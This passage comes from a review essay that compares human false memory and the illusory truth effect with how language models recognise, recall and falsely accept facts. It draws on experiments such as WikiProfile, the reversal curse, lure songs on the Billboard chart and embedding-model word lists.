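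In a toy example, the theme word has ten features, all +1. Each list word has one feature changed to −1, a different one for each word, and the person stores every list word perfectly. The theme word then matches each trace on nine features and mismatches on one, so its similarity to each is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A studied word matches its own trace perfectly but differs from every other trace on two features, so its similarity to each of those is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

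With five words on the list, the theme word scores 5 × 0.8³ = 2.56, a studied word scores 1³ + 4 × 0.6³ ≈ 1.86, and an unrelated word scores about 0. The theme word is the most familiar, even though it was never on the list, because it is fairly close to all five traces, while each studied word is very close to one trace and less close to the other four.

| Words on the list | Score of a studied word | Score of the theme word |
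|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 1.86 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 2.94 | 5.12 |

In the model, longer lists raise the theme word's score more than the studied words' scores. People behave similarly, at least in recall, since Kerry Robinson and Roediger found in 1997 that people falsely recalled theme words more often after studying longer lists. The result also depends on how much weight the model gives close matches. A judge who looks for one very close match is harder to fool than one who adds up many moderate ones. If the model raised similarities to the ninth power instead of cubing them, the theme word in the five-word example would score 0.67 and a studied word 1.04.

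Global matching can also explain the "river" list if "faucet" and "river" share a water-related feature. But Tringali and Huff describe a result that is harder to explain this way. Some participants tried to guess the missing theme word after studying each list. Compared with people who had simply recalled the list, they later accepted fewer theme words for ordinary lists but more for lists like the one for "river". Guessing doesn't change the features that "river" shares with "faucet", so shared features don't explain the increase. Guessing may, however, strengthen the associations that lead to "river".

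### When ease feels like memory

A word can also seem familiar because of something that happens during the test. People read a word more easily if they have seen it recently, and they can use this ease, or fluency, as a sign that they studied it. This usually works, but it can lead them to accept a word they didn't study if it is easy to read for another reason.

The early psychologist Edward Titchener gave an example of false familiarity in which someone glances across a street, gets distracted by a shop window, and then crosses with the feeling of having crossed that street before. Larry Jacoby and Kevin Whitehouse tried to produce the same effect in 1989. Their participants studied a list of words and then took a recognition test in which a word appeared before each test word and sometimes matched it. In the short condition, this first word appeared for 50 milliseconds in one experiment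 and 16 in another. In the long condition, people had time to read it.

People were more likely to call a test word old if a matching word had flashed briefly before it, and less likely if the matching word had flashed for longer. Jacoby and Whitehouse concluded that people who didn't notice the flashed word attributed the extra fluency to the study list, while those who noticed it knew why the test word seemed easy and overcorrected. *Judgment heuristics and recognition memory* (Higham and Vokey, 2000) reports that when the words matched, people accepted 36% of new words after a short flash and 24% after a long one in the first experiment, and 26% and 21% in the second.

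The explanation doesn't require the flashed words to be invisible. *Awareness, False Recognition, and the Jacoby-Whitehouse Effect* replicated the result, but found that people could judge far better than chance whether a briefly flashed word matched the test word. Other laboratories have also replicated the result, but not always. *Electrophysiological correlates associated with contributions of perceptual and conceptual fluency to familiarity* reports that matching flashes sped up people's responses to new words but did not increase how many they accepted.

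People can treat the same experience as evidence for or against having studied a word, depending on what they think caused it. Higham and Vokey asked participants to name a flashed word and then judge whether that same word was old. In their first experiment, people were more likely to call a word old if they had managed to name it, the opposite of what Jacoby and Whitehouse found. Higham and Vokey suggest that people were treating success at naming as evidence that the word was old. This was reasonable, since with the shorter flashes people named 32% of studied words and only 23% of new ones. When Higham and Vokey made the long flashes much longer, so that success had an obvious cause, people who had named the word became less likely to call it old.

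Familiarity from one task can affect a different judgement. Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, had people read out names that weren't famous, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, some while also listening for particular digits. The experimenters then told everyone that none of these names was famous and asked them to pick out famous names from a mixed list. People who had been distracted were more likely to call Sebastian Weisdorf famous than they were a new name. The name felt familiar to them, but they often couldn't remember why.

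### Repeated statements seem truer

Fluency also affects judgements of truth, of how clear a word looks and of how long it stayed on the screen (Bernstein, 2005). Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino reported in 1977 that people give higher truth ratings to statements they have met before, which psychologists now call the illusory truth effect. They asked students to rate 60 plausible statements about subjects such as politics, sport and the arts, on three occasions two weeks apart. Some statements appeared every time and the rest were new. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether true or false, and did not change for the others.

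In a 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies, Alice Dechêne and colleagues found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones in the same session by about 0.49 standard deviations. Ratings of the same statements rose by about 0.39 standard deviations after repetition. These moderate effects are far smaller than the lure effect in Roediger and McDermott's experiments. Repetition makes a false statement somewhat more acceptable, but usually not as acceptable as a true one.

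In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised students' truth ratings of false statements even when their answers on a later test showed that they knew the right fact. The students read statements and rated how interesting they were, then rated the truth of those statements and some new ones, and finally took a multiple-choice test of the facts. Many researchers had assumed that knowledge would protect people from this effect, which Hasher and colleagues had studied using statements that few students would know to be true or false.

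Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how this could happen. In one, people consult their knowledge and use fluency only if they find nothing. In the other, people sometimes answer from fluency without consulting their knowledge at all. Let K be the probability that someone retrieves the relevant fact when she looks for it, F the probability that she relies on the fluency of a repeated statement, and G the probability that she guesses "true" when she has nothing else to go on. For a repeated false statement, the models give:

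Knowledge first: P("true") = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Fluency first: P("true") = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose a person has an 80% chance of knowing the right answer (K = 0.8), a 30% chance of relying on fluency when a statement is repeated (F = 0.3), and a 50% chance of guessing "true" when she uses neither (G = 0.5). Under both models, she accepts 10% of new false statements. Repetition raises this to 13% if she consults her knowledge first, and to 37% if fluency can come first. The second model fitted the students' true-or-false answers better. Knowing the right answer still helps in this model, but only when she doesn't rely on fluency.

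### How people reject lures

A person who remembers the right item can use it to reject a similar wrong one, which psychologists call recall-to-reject. Someone who studied "frog" may find "frogs" very familiar on the test, but then recall that the word was singular. Jacoby and colleagues found a similar effect after people read a list of nonfamous names. Those who had read the list without distraction were less likely to call its names famous than new nonfamous names, since remembering a name from the list proved that it wasn't famous.

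Recalling something lets a person reject a lure only if what they recall rules the lure out. Recalling that Canberra is Australia's capital rules out Sydney, because a country normally has one capital. Recalling "bed" and "dream" from a word list doesn't rule out "sleep", because all three could have been on the list. To reject "sleep" this way, a person would have to remember the whole list, or have noticed while studying it that "sleep" was missing. This is probably part of why theme words are so hard to reject.

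Warnings work best when they help people notice that the theme word is missing from the list. Roediger and his colleagues found that a warning about false memories reduced them if it came before the lists, but had no effect if it came afterwards, just before the test. McDermott and Roediger showed in 1998 that even people who were explicitly warned and tested immediately after a list still accepted many theme words. The guessing experiment also suggests that people need to be able to identify the theme, since trying to name it helped them when it was obvious but made things worse when it was not.

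People can also reject a word because they think they would remember it better if they had studied it. Daniel Schacter, Lana Israel and Carrie Racine (1999) found that both younger and older adults accepted fewer related lures if they had studied pictures along with the words. They called this strategy the distinctiveness heuristic. Someone who studied pictures can reason that if "sleep" had been on the list, she would remember its picture. Unlike with recall-to-reject, she doesn't need to remember any other item. But she must remember such details for most of the studied items, or she will reject many of them too. Chad Dodson and Amanda Hege reported in 2005 that the benefit disappeared when people had to answer quickly, which suggests that people need time to search for the missing details.

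Answering quickly doesn't always remove the benefit of studying pictures, however. People who study pictures are also less susceptible to Jacoby and Whitehouse's flashed words, even when they answer quickly. Here, the pictures may change what people look for in memory from the start, rather than give them a check to make afterwards.

Response-deadline experiments show how acceptance changes over the first second or two. The experimenter shows a word and then signals the person to answer immediately, varying the delay before the signal from trial to trial. Hintzman and Curran used this method in 1994 with words that switched between singular and plural. With more time, people became steadily better at accepting studied words and rejecting unrelated ones. When people had studied "frog" and were shown "frogs", false acceptances first rose and then fell as the delay increased.

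Familiarity followed by slower recollection would produce this pattern. If J is the probability that someone has recalled the original word and noticed the mismatch by the time she answers, then:

P(accept the lure) = (1 − J) × P(the lure is familiar enough)

At the earliest signal, she might find 20% of lures familiar enough and have recalled nothing, so she accepts 20%. A little later, 60% seem familiar enough and J is still 0, so she accepts 60%. With more time, J reaches 0.5 and acceptance falls to 30%.

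A single process could also produce the rise and fall if people take in the letters that "frog" and "frogs" share before they take in the final "s". Either way, people accept the lure most often when they have had time to notice the resemblance but not the difference. More time helps them reject "frogs" because they can find the difference, but it may not help with "sleep", where there may be no difference to find unless they noticed during study that the word was missing or have some detail to look for.

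## Facts that language models recognise but cannot recall

A language model that can't say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club may never have learned that it was Oasis, or it may have learned the fact but be unable to retrieve it when asked this way. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test to distinguish these failures. The strongest models they tested had stored nearly all the facts but often failed to recall them.

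### Stored facts and recalled facts

The test, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The ten questions are:

- Two that show the model the Wikipedia text leading up to Paterson's name. In one the model finishes the sentence, and in the other it answers a question about who the bassist was.
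- Four without the text. Two ask who the bassist was, and two ask which band he formed.
- Four multiple-choice versions of the questions without the text.

Each of thirteen models answered every question eight times with "thinking" (writing out intermediate text before the answer) and eight times without. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model, without thinking, passes at least one of the two questions that come with the Wikipedia text. They count it as known only if the model passes all four open questions that come without the text. The text cues the model with the setting in which it probably learned the fact, much as "whisky" helped Thomson and Tulving's participants recall "water".

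| Model | Stored | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 57% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 37% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 1% | 2% |

Facts that the model had stored but could not recall made up 26% of the test for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5 when the models answered without thinking. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%.

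The definitions account for part of this gap, because a model has to pass only one of two questions to store a fact but all four to know it. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would store 99% of the facts and know 66%. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the effect is smaller.

The same problem affects the results for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. It recalled 63% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 85% of those from the most-visited. Calderon and colleagues conclude that rare facts are mostly present but hard to recall. They may be right, but the stricter criterion for recall would also make the difference in recall look larger.

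The effect of thinking is better evidence that models store facts they can't recall. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of those they had not stored. None of the facts takes several steps to work out, so thinking probably helped the models find the answer rather than deduce it. The models also became more consistent, which would not have happened if thinking had only made their guesses more varied.

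*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that thinking lets models recall simple facts that they otherwise can't, but that a model which invents facts while thinking is more likely to give a wrong final answer. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models don't do this kind of thinking as well as they could by default, and that training can improve it.

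### Reversed questions

GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked it to name a parent of each of 1,000 celebrities, and it did so 79% of the time. When given those parents, it named the child 33% of the time. They also trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model then gave the right name for 97% of the descriptions, but almost never the right description for a name.

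Berglund and colleagues described this as a failure to generalise from "A is B" to "B is A". WikiProfile suggests that at least some of it is a failure of recall. GPT-5 without thinking could answer direct questions for 83% of the facts it had stored and reversed questions for 74%. When the models chose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap on open questions from nine percentage points to two.

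Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found a much larger difference between the two formats, and also found a difference in the opposite direction. They trained models on invented people, putting the name first for some and the description first for others. The table shows the results for LLaMA3-8B. Scores for open questions measure how much of the right answer's wording the model produced. Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

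| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94% | 72% |
| Name first | Description | 3% | 78% |
| Description first | Description | 86% | 31% |
| Description first | Name | 5% | 28% |

The second row shows facts that the model recognises but can't recall. The third row shows facts that it can recall but hardly recognises, like the words Tulving's students produced after failing to tick them on a list.

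Lin and colleagues think this happens because models start from the names in the options. If a model learned "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", it can recall what each person named in the options did. This doesn't work if it learned the description first, because it then can't recall the description from the name. When Lin and colleagues asked a model that had learned descriptions first to write down the relevant fact before choosing, it credited *Abyssal Melodies* to Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, and picked him. Seeing the right answer therefore helps a model, as it does a person, only if the answer is a cue it can use.

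### What multiple choice cannot show

A model can pick the right option without knowing that it is right. One WikiProfile question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model can rule out Friends Again without having heard of Paterson.

Asking each question eight times removes most of the effect of random guessing, but not of guessing after ruling out some options. A model that guesses at random among four options each time has about a 3% chance of getting more than half right. If it can rule out two options and guesses at random between the other two, the chance is about 36%. If it instead picks the same one of those remaining two every time, without knowing which is right, it will get more than half right on half of such questions.

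The comparison between direct and reversed questions also depends on the wrong options, which differ between the two. In WikiProfile, the wrong options match the right answer in type and theme, but those for the reversed questions may still be easier to rule out. Such a difference would explain Lin and colleagues' results less readily, since they drew their wrong options at random from the other people in the same set of training sentences.

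### Right answers that a model never gives

A stronger test compares the right answer with many wrong ones that the model finds plausible. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or manufactured a product. They collected 1,000 answers to each question, added the right answer if it was missing, and scored every candidate in several ways. One score was the probability that the model would write the answer. Another was the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. A third came from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

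They measured knowledge of a fact as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scored higher. The "True" score did better than the writing probability for every model and every type of fact. The probe beat the best of the other scores by 40% on average, though by only 14% for Llama.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model answered "BMW" with 76% probability and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When asked to judge the candidates, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 98% probability of being correct. It recognised an answer it had failed to produce, but accepted a lure just as readily. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" 47% and "BMW Group" 7%.

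In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it. Filtering can't recover these answers because it only chooses among those the model has written. Picking the answer with the best probe score raised accuracy from 21% to 24%, but accuracy would have reached 32% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. The probe's success doesn't show that a model can use the same information when asked for its verdict, and in the B58 example the model did not.

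### Learning to recognise before learning to recall

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied when a gap appears between recognising a fact and producing it. They invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten differently worded sentences about each. They then trained eight models on the sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families. Some test questions asked for the answer, and others asked whether a given answer was correct. The models saw none of these questions during training.

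All eight models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. The gap usually closed with more training, but it persisted throughout in Phi-4 Mini. Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented answers, while their ability to verify them fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher point. Larger models and those trained longer on the invented facts kept more of their ability to verify them.

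One likely reason is that a yes/no decision needs less information than a full answer. Picking one name out of 1,000 equally likely ones takes about ten bits, and a yes or no takes at most one. A model that has learned only that the drug's name starts with "Hoi" can accept "Hoibalbali" and reject most other names, but it can't write the name out. It would also accept any other drug name that starts with "Hoi".

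The experiment doesn't show how much the models knew when they began to verify correctly. The wrong statements that Davidson and colleagues describe pair an invented name with a real one, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. A model could reject these and accept the true ones just by associating the invented names with one another, without knowing which drug treats which disease. Lin and colleagues' test was harder to pass this way because all the options came from the training sentences. Models that had learned the name first still chose correctly about three-quarters of the time.

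Song and colleagues had earlier found no gap when they tested Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had seen those facts often enough for the gap to close.

### A disputed basketball score

To describe the gap in numbers, Davidson and colleagues define one score for producing answers and another for verifying them:

U_G = P(produce the right answer)

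U_V = (1 − α) × P(accept the right answer) + α × P(reject a wrong answer)

Each probability is an average over the facts in the test, and α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. Since always saying yes or always saying no can score well when α is close to 0 or 1, they also subtract what the better of those two strategies would get:

U_V′ = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

They then tested commercial models on real events from 2002 to 2024, including the scores of NBA games. For games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If half of the proposed scores are wrong, U_V is 0.84 and U_V′ is 0.34. If only one in ten is wrong, U_V is 0.81, so a user would do better to accept every score without asking the model, which gives 0.90.

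Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of one of these games, and Alice is right. They ask GPT-5.4 about each score separately. If the two verdicts are independent, the possible outcomes are:

| Scores accepted | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alice's | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Only Bob's | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Neither | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

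When the model accepts exactly one score, that score is Alice's in 97% of cases. But in 27% of all cases the model accepts both scores or neither, which leaves the dispute unsettled.

For a model that checks its own answers, Davidson and colleagues set α to the model's error rate, 1 − U_G. Here that is also 0.5, so GPT-5.4 would again score 0.84 if it rejected its own mistakes as often as it rejected the wrong scores in the test. It might not, because the wrong scores were real scores that the researchers had changed by 1 to 10 points, whereas the model's own mistakes are answers to which it had already assigned a high probability.

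The difference between 50% and 84% also overstates how many more scores the model recognises than it recalls. A model that knew half the scores and guessed about the rest would verify 75% correctly. The standard correction for guessing, which Freund and colleagues used on their students' results, lowers 84% to 68%, so the gap is about 18 points rather than 34.

### Model size, reasoning effort and saying yes

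Davidson and colleagues also tested daily closing values of the S&P 500 share index and winning lottery numbers. They expected the models to have seen the most text about share prices and the least about the lottery. The table gives averages over all three kinds of fact, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

| Model | Produces the right answer | Accepts the right answer | Accepts a wrong answer |
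|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 71% |

These averages give little sign of facts that the models recognise but can't produce. If GPT-5.4 knew only the 45% of answers it can produce and guessed on the rest, it would verify 72.5% correctly, and it scored 73%. The same calculation predicts every other model's score to within two points, except for Nano, which did worse than chance. The averages may still hide gaps like the one for basketball scores in 2013. Many of the wrong candidates were also close to the right answers, such as index values within 2% of the true figure, so a model with only a rough idea of the answer would struggle to reject them.

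False acceptance rises as the models get smaller. Davidson and colleagues measure the tendency to say yes as the rate of accepting right answers minus the rate of rejecting wrong ones. In the Gemini family, this difference was −1 point for the largest model, 14 for the middle one and 22 for the smallest. In the GPT family, it was already 18 points for the largest model and 20 for the smallest.

More reasoning made the GPT models more likely to accept answers. When Davidson and colleagues raised the effort setting from low to medium, GPT-5.4 Mini accepted 91% of right answers instead of 71%, but also 57% of wrong ones instead of 46%. Its bias towards accepting answers rose from 18 points to 49, and GPT-5.4's rose from 18 to 29. The two larger Gemini models barely changed. The smallest lost its bias completely, mainly because it accepted fewer right answers.

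The extra effort did not help any of the models produce more answers, which seems to conflict with the large gains from thinking on WikiProfile. But Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, whereas Davidson and colleagues compared two levels of thinking. Thinking about related facts may also help less with recalling an exact score or index value than with recalling a bassist's name.

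Some verdicts had little to do with memory. In one response about a 2002 lottery draw, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the numbers because it reasoned that statements in prompts like this are usually accurate. In another, it concluded that someone had probably made up the numbers to test it.

### Old answers as lures

In the last part of the training experiment, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every sentence about the invented facts to give new answers and continued training. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked about each answer in turn, they often accepted both the old and the new one. Davidson and colleagues call this a multi-verse state.

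The training sentences never stated that the old answer was wrong, and ordinary text rarely does either. An article about a new record holder may not mention the previous one. Accepting both answers is reasonable for some of the invented facts, since two drugs can cure the same disease.

A model that produces an answer gives only one, usually the strongest, while a model that judges answers one at a time can accept any whose strength passes its criterion. If a new answer has a strength of 0.9, an old one 0.7, and the criterion is 0.5, the model will tend to produce the new answer but accept either. People can avoid accepting both by recalling the right answer and using it to reject the other (recall-to-reject), provided that only one can be right.

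Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini models whether a song had held a certain position on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, in a certain week. Only one song holds each position in a given week, so only one song can be correct. The researchers chose some of the wrong songs at random from the top ten, while others had held the same position one, three or five weeks earlier or later. This directly tests for a lure effect, with the songs from neighbouring weeks as lures and the random songs as the baseline.

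The models rejected lures less often than random songs. In a regression that controlled for the year and the number of weeks between the charts, the odds of rejection were about 42% lower for lures with GPT-5.4 (coefficient −0.54) and 37% lower with Gemini 3 Flash (−0.47). If GPT-5.4 rejected 80% of random songs, for example, it would reject about 70% of lures. The effect was strongest for songs from one week away and weakened towards five weeks. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with songs from earlier weeks than later ones, while the direction made little difference for Gemini 3 Flash.

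The baseline songs also came from the top ten, which made them fairly plausible too, so the lure effect would probably be larger against songs that had never charted. It is less clear that the models were accepting outdated answers. A song that was third last week is often second or fourth this week, so a model that remembers roughly where each song stood would make the same mistakes. Comparing last week's number three with another song equally close to third place this week would help separate the two explanations.

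## Tests of false memory and illusory truth repeated on language models

Davidson and colleagues tested models on facts learned in training, with songs from neighbouring weeks as lures. Other researchers have given models the psychologists' tests, putting a word list or a repeated statement in the prompt and then asking about it. On the word lists, models make far fewer errors than people, probably because the list is still in the prompt when they answer.

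### Word lists in the prompt

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 a test much like Roediger and McDermott's second experiment. The model read 120 words from eight of the original lists, then labelled 48 words as old or new, either straight away or after some maths problems. It had read half of the 48 words. The rest were the theme words of those eight lists and of four others it had not read, plus some ordinary words from the four unread lists.

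The table compares GPT-4.1 with Roediger and McDermott's students, using the lists after which the students did arithmetic.

| Kind of word | GPT-4.1 accepted | Students accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Studied | 100% | 65% |
| Theme word, not studied | 11% | 72% |
| Other words, not studied | 5% | 11% |

GPT-4.1's lure effect was about 6 percentage points, compared with 61 for the students (or 56 if the baseline is theme words from lists they had not heard). The resemblance to the human effect is slight, though Cao and colleagues describe the result as highly consistent with it. The test had so few theme words that 11% is about one word each time. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, accepted every studied word and no theme words.

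Language models are very good at copying from their context window, the text they can draw on while answering. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. All six could repeat 50 digits with at least 99% accuracy, whereas people manage about seven digits. The models did much worse when they had to change what they had read, with accuracy at reversing 15 digits ranging from 0% to 83%.

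A 2025 draft of the same study included the word lists. Smaller models made errors on theme words, and larger ones were nearly perfect. People falsely recognise about 70% of the theme words on those lists. Model size can't be the whole explanation, since Cao and colleagues found errors in GPT-4.1 but none in two much weaker models. GPT-4.1 is several generations old, so its error rate may not apply to current models.

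### Memory in the context and memory in the weights

A language model can refer back to the list during the word-list test. The students heard each list once and then had to rely on memory, but GPT-4.1 had the list in its context and could compare "sleep" with every word on it through attention, the mechanism that relates each word to the ones before it.

A model has no such copy of its training text. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and spreads information about each fact across them. GPT-5.4 had no chart to consult when it accepted songs from neighbouring weeks, so its situation was more like the students'.

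A judge with a reference answer in its prompt can look the answer up, and the word-list results suggest that related wrong answers will rarely fool it. That fits Chandak and colleagues' finding that a reference helps a judge much more than extra size does. The word-list results provide very little evidence about a judge that has to rely on its weights.

### When lookup fails

Language models retrieve facts from their context less reliably when many of the facts share the same parts. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read 32 sentences, each placing a person in a location, and asked it about those pairs and about new combinations of the same people and locations. The model answered 99% of the questions correctly when each person and location appeared in one sentence, and 91.5% when each appeared in two. People also find facts that share parts harder to retrieve, which psychologists call the fan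 effect.

In a larger experiment, GPT-4.1 read 980 pairs of invented names for objects and locations. Some names appeared in only one pair and others in as many as 20. For names that appeared once, the model accepted 97% of the pairs it had read and 17% of the recombined ones. For names that appeared 20 times, it accepted 99% of the pairs it had read and 52.5% of the recombined ones. Between these two conditions, d′ fell from about 2.8 to 2.2 and c fell from about −0.5 to −1.2, so the model was both worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart and more biased toward accepting a pair.

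The test also put all 1,960 questions into one growing context, and false acceptances rose from 13% in the first 280 questions to 65% in the last 280.

Cao and colleagues used the model's output probabilities to investigate why. They defined the evidence for a pair as:

evidence = log [P("old") / P("new")]

A positive value means that the model favours "old". In ACT-R, John Anderson's theory of memory, a name splits its activation among all the facts it appears in. The strength of its link to each fact is S − ln(fan), where S is the maximum strength and fan is the number of facts. Going from one fact to 20 lowers the strength by about 3, so the evidence for studied pairs should weaken.

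Instead, it rose from 6.6 to 8.3 on average, while the evidence for recombined pairs rose from −4.7 to about 0. Global-matching models such as MINERVA 2 explain this more easily, because each half of a recombined pair matches many stored facts and the partial matches add up, even though no single fact contains both halves.

A judge that checks a summary against a long document could make the same mistake. If the document mentions many people and dates, a summary can pair a real name with a real date from a different sentence. Cao and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect judges to miss such errors, although few judges answer 1,960 questions in one context. The experiment had no wrong pairs made from unfamiliar names, so it can't show how much familiar parts contributed to the false acceptance.

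### Theme words in an embedding model

An embedding model turns a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Search systems use these vectors to find passages related to a query. The usual measure of how close two vectors a and b are is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

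Here a · b means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, ran 24 word lists through the embedding model BGE-large. They counted a test word as recognised if its similarity to the stored list passed a threshold. They tried thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and chose 0.82, where the model accepted no unrelated words. At that threshold it accepted 14 of the 24 theme words (58.3%). They compare this with a human rate of about 55%, and emphasise that they adjusted nothing to produce the match.

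The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rate depends heavily on the threshold. The paper gives the scores of four theme words: 0.819 for "rough", 0.821 for "sleep", 0.830 for "needle" and 0.835 for "sweet". A threshold of 0.81 would accept all four, and one of 0.84 would reject them all. Requiring no false acceptances of unrelated words also makes the threshold depend on the highest-scoring unrelated word, so a different set of unrelated words could give a quite different rate. Ray Barman and colleagues call the choice a convention.

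The human figure is also a questionable comparison. Roediger and McDermott's students produced 55% of the theme words when recalling the lists, but accepted between 72% and 84% of them in the recognition tests, which are closer to the embedding model's task.

Over a wide range of thresholds, the model accepted theme words more often than unrelated ones, so the lure effect doesn't depend on one choice of threshold. For the four lists with published scores, unrelated words averaged between 0.67 and 0.70, well below the theme words.

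This part of the result is not very surprising, since embedding models give related words similar vectors. *From vector spaces to DRM lists* describes software that psychologists can use to create new word lists for false-memory experiments from such vectors.

The embedding model can separate theme words from studied words better than people can. Studied words scored 1.000, as expected if the score is the similarity to the closest word on the list. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore accept every studied word and reject all four theme words above. No threshold would have worked well for the students, because their d′ between studied words and theme words was close to zero. Looking for one exact match, instead of adding up many moderate ones as MINERVA 2 does, avoids mistaking theme words for studied words.

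Exact matching doesn't work when the right answer can be worded in several ways. A checker that compares a candidate's vector with a reference answer's vector has to accept some similarity scores below 1, or it will reject correct paraphrases. Lowering the threshold may let in wrong answers on the same subject. A language model given both answers can use more information than their similarity, so the embedding result doesn't directly apply to it.

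Similar material also interferes with retrieval. In another experiment, Ray Barman and colleagues stored one sentence from each of 200 Wikipedia articles as vectors reduced to 64 numbers, and added noise that increased with a sentence's simulated age. With no competing sentences, the system retrieved the right one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they added 10,000 sentences from other articles, and to 88% when they added 10,000 from the same articles.

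Ray Barman and colleagues note that they used only English text, and that BGE-large is a model for sentences, so another model might give different rates for single words. They expect systems that store the source of each item, or verify it explicitly, to make fewer of these errors. They declare financial interests in the company Dynamis Labs.

### Repeated statements

In 2023, GPT-3 seemed to show the illusory truth effect much as people do. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, tested 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants, using 100 statements such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, sentiment or importance, and then rated another 32, half of which had appeared before. They described the effect of having seen a statement as:

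new rating = old rating + offset + tilt × (old rating − 3.5)

The offset is the change in rating for a statement in the middle of the 1-to-6 scale. For truth, it was 0.26 for people and 0.54 for GPT-3. The tilt was −0.15 for people and −0.18 for GPT-3, so statements with lower ratings gained more. With GPT-3, a statement otherwise rated 2 rose to about 2.8, and one otherwise rated 5 rose to about 5.3. Ratings of interest, sentiment and importance did not rise reliably for people or GPT-3.

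The effect on truth ratings also disappeared in both groups if the participant had already rated the same statement for truth. GPT-3 might have repeated its earlier rating, which was in the prompt. Some of its ratings were odd. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" the highest possible truth rating, while people gave it an average of 2.

Results differ among newer models. For *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) collected 336,000 ratings of Griffin and colleagues' statements from four small models. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five news feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in all five feeds. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for repeated statements than for new ones.

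| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
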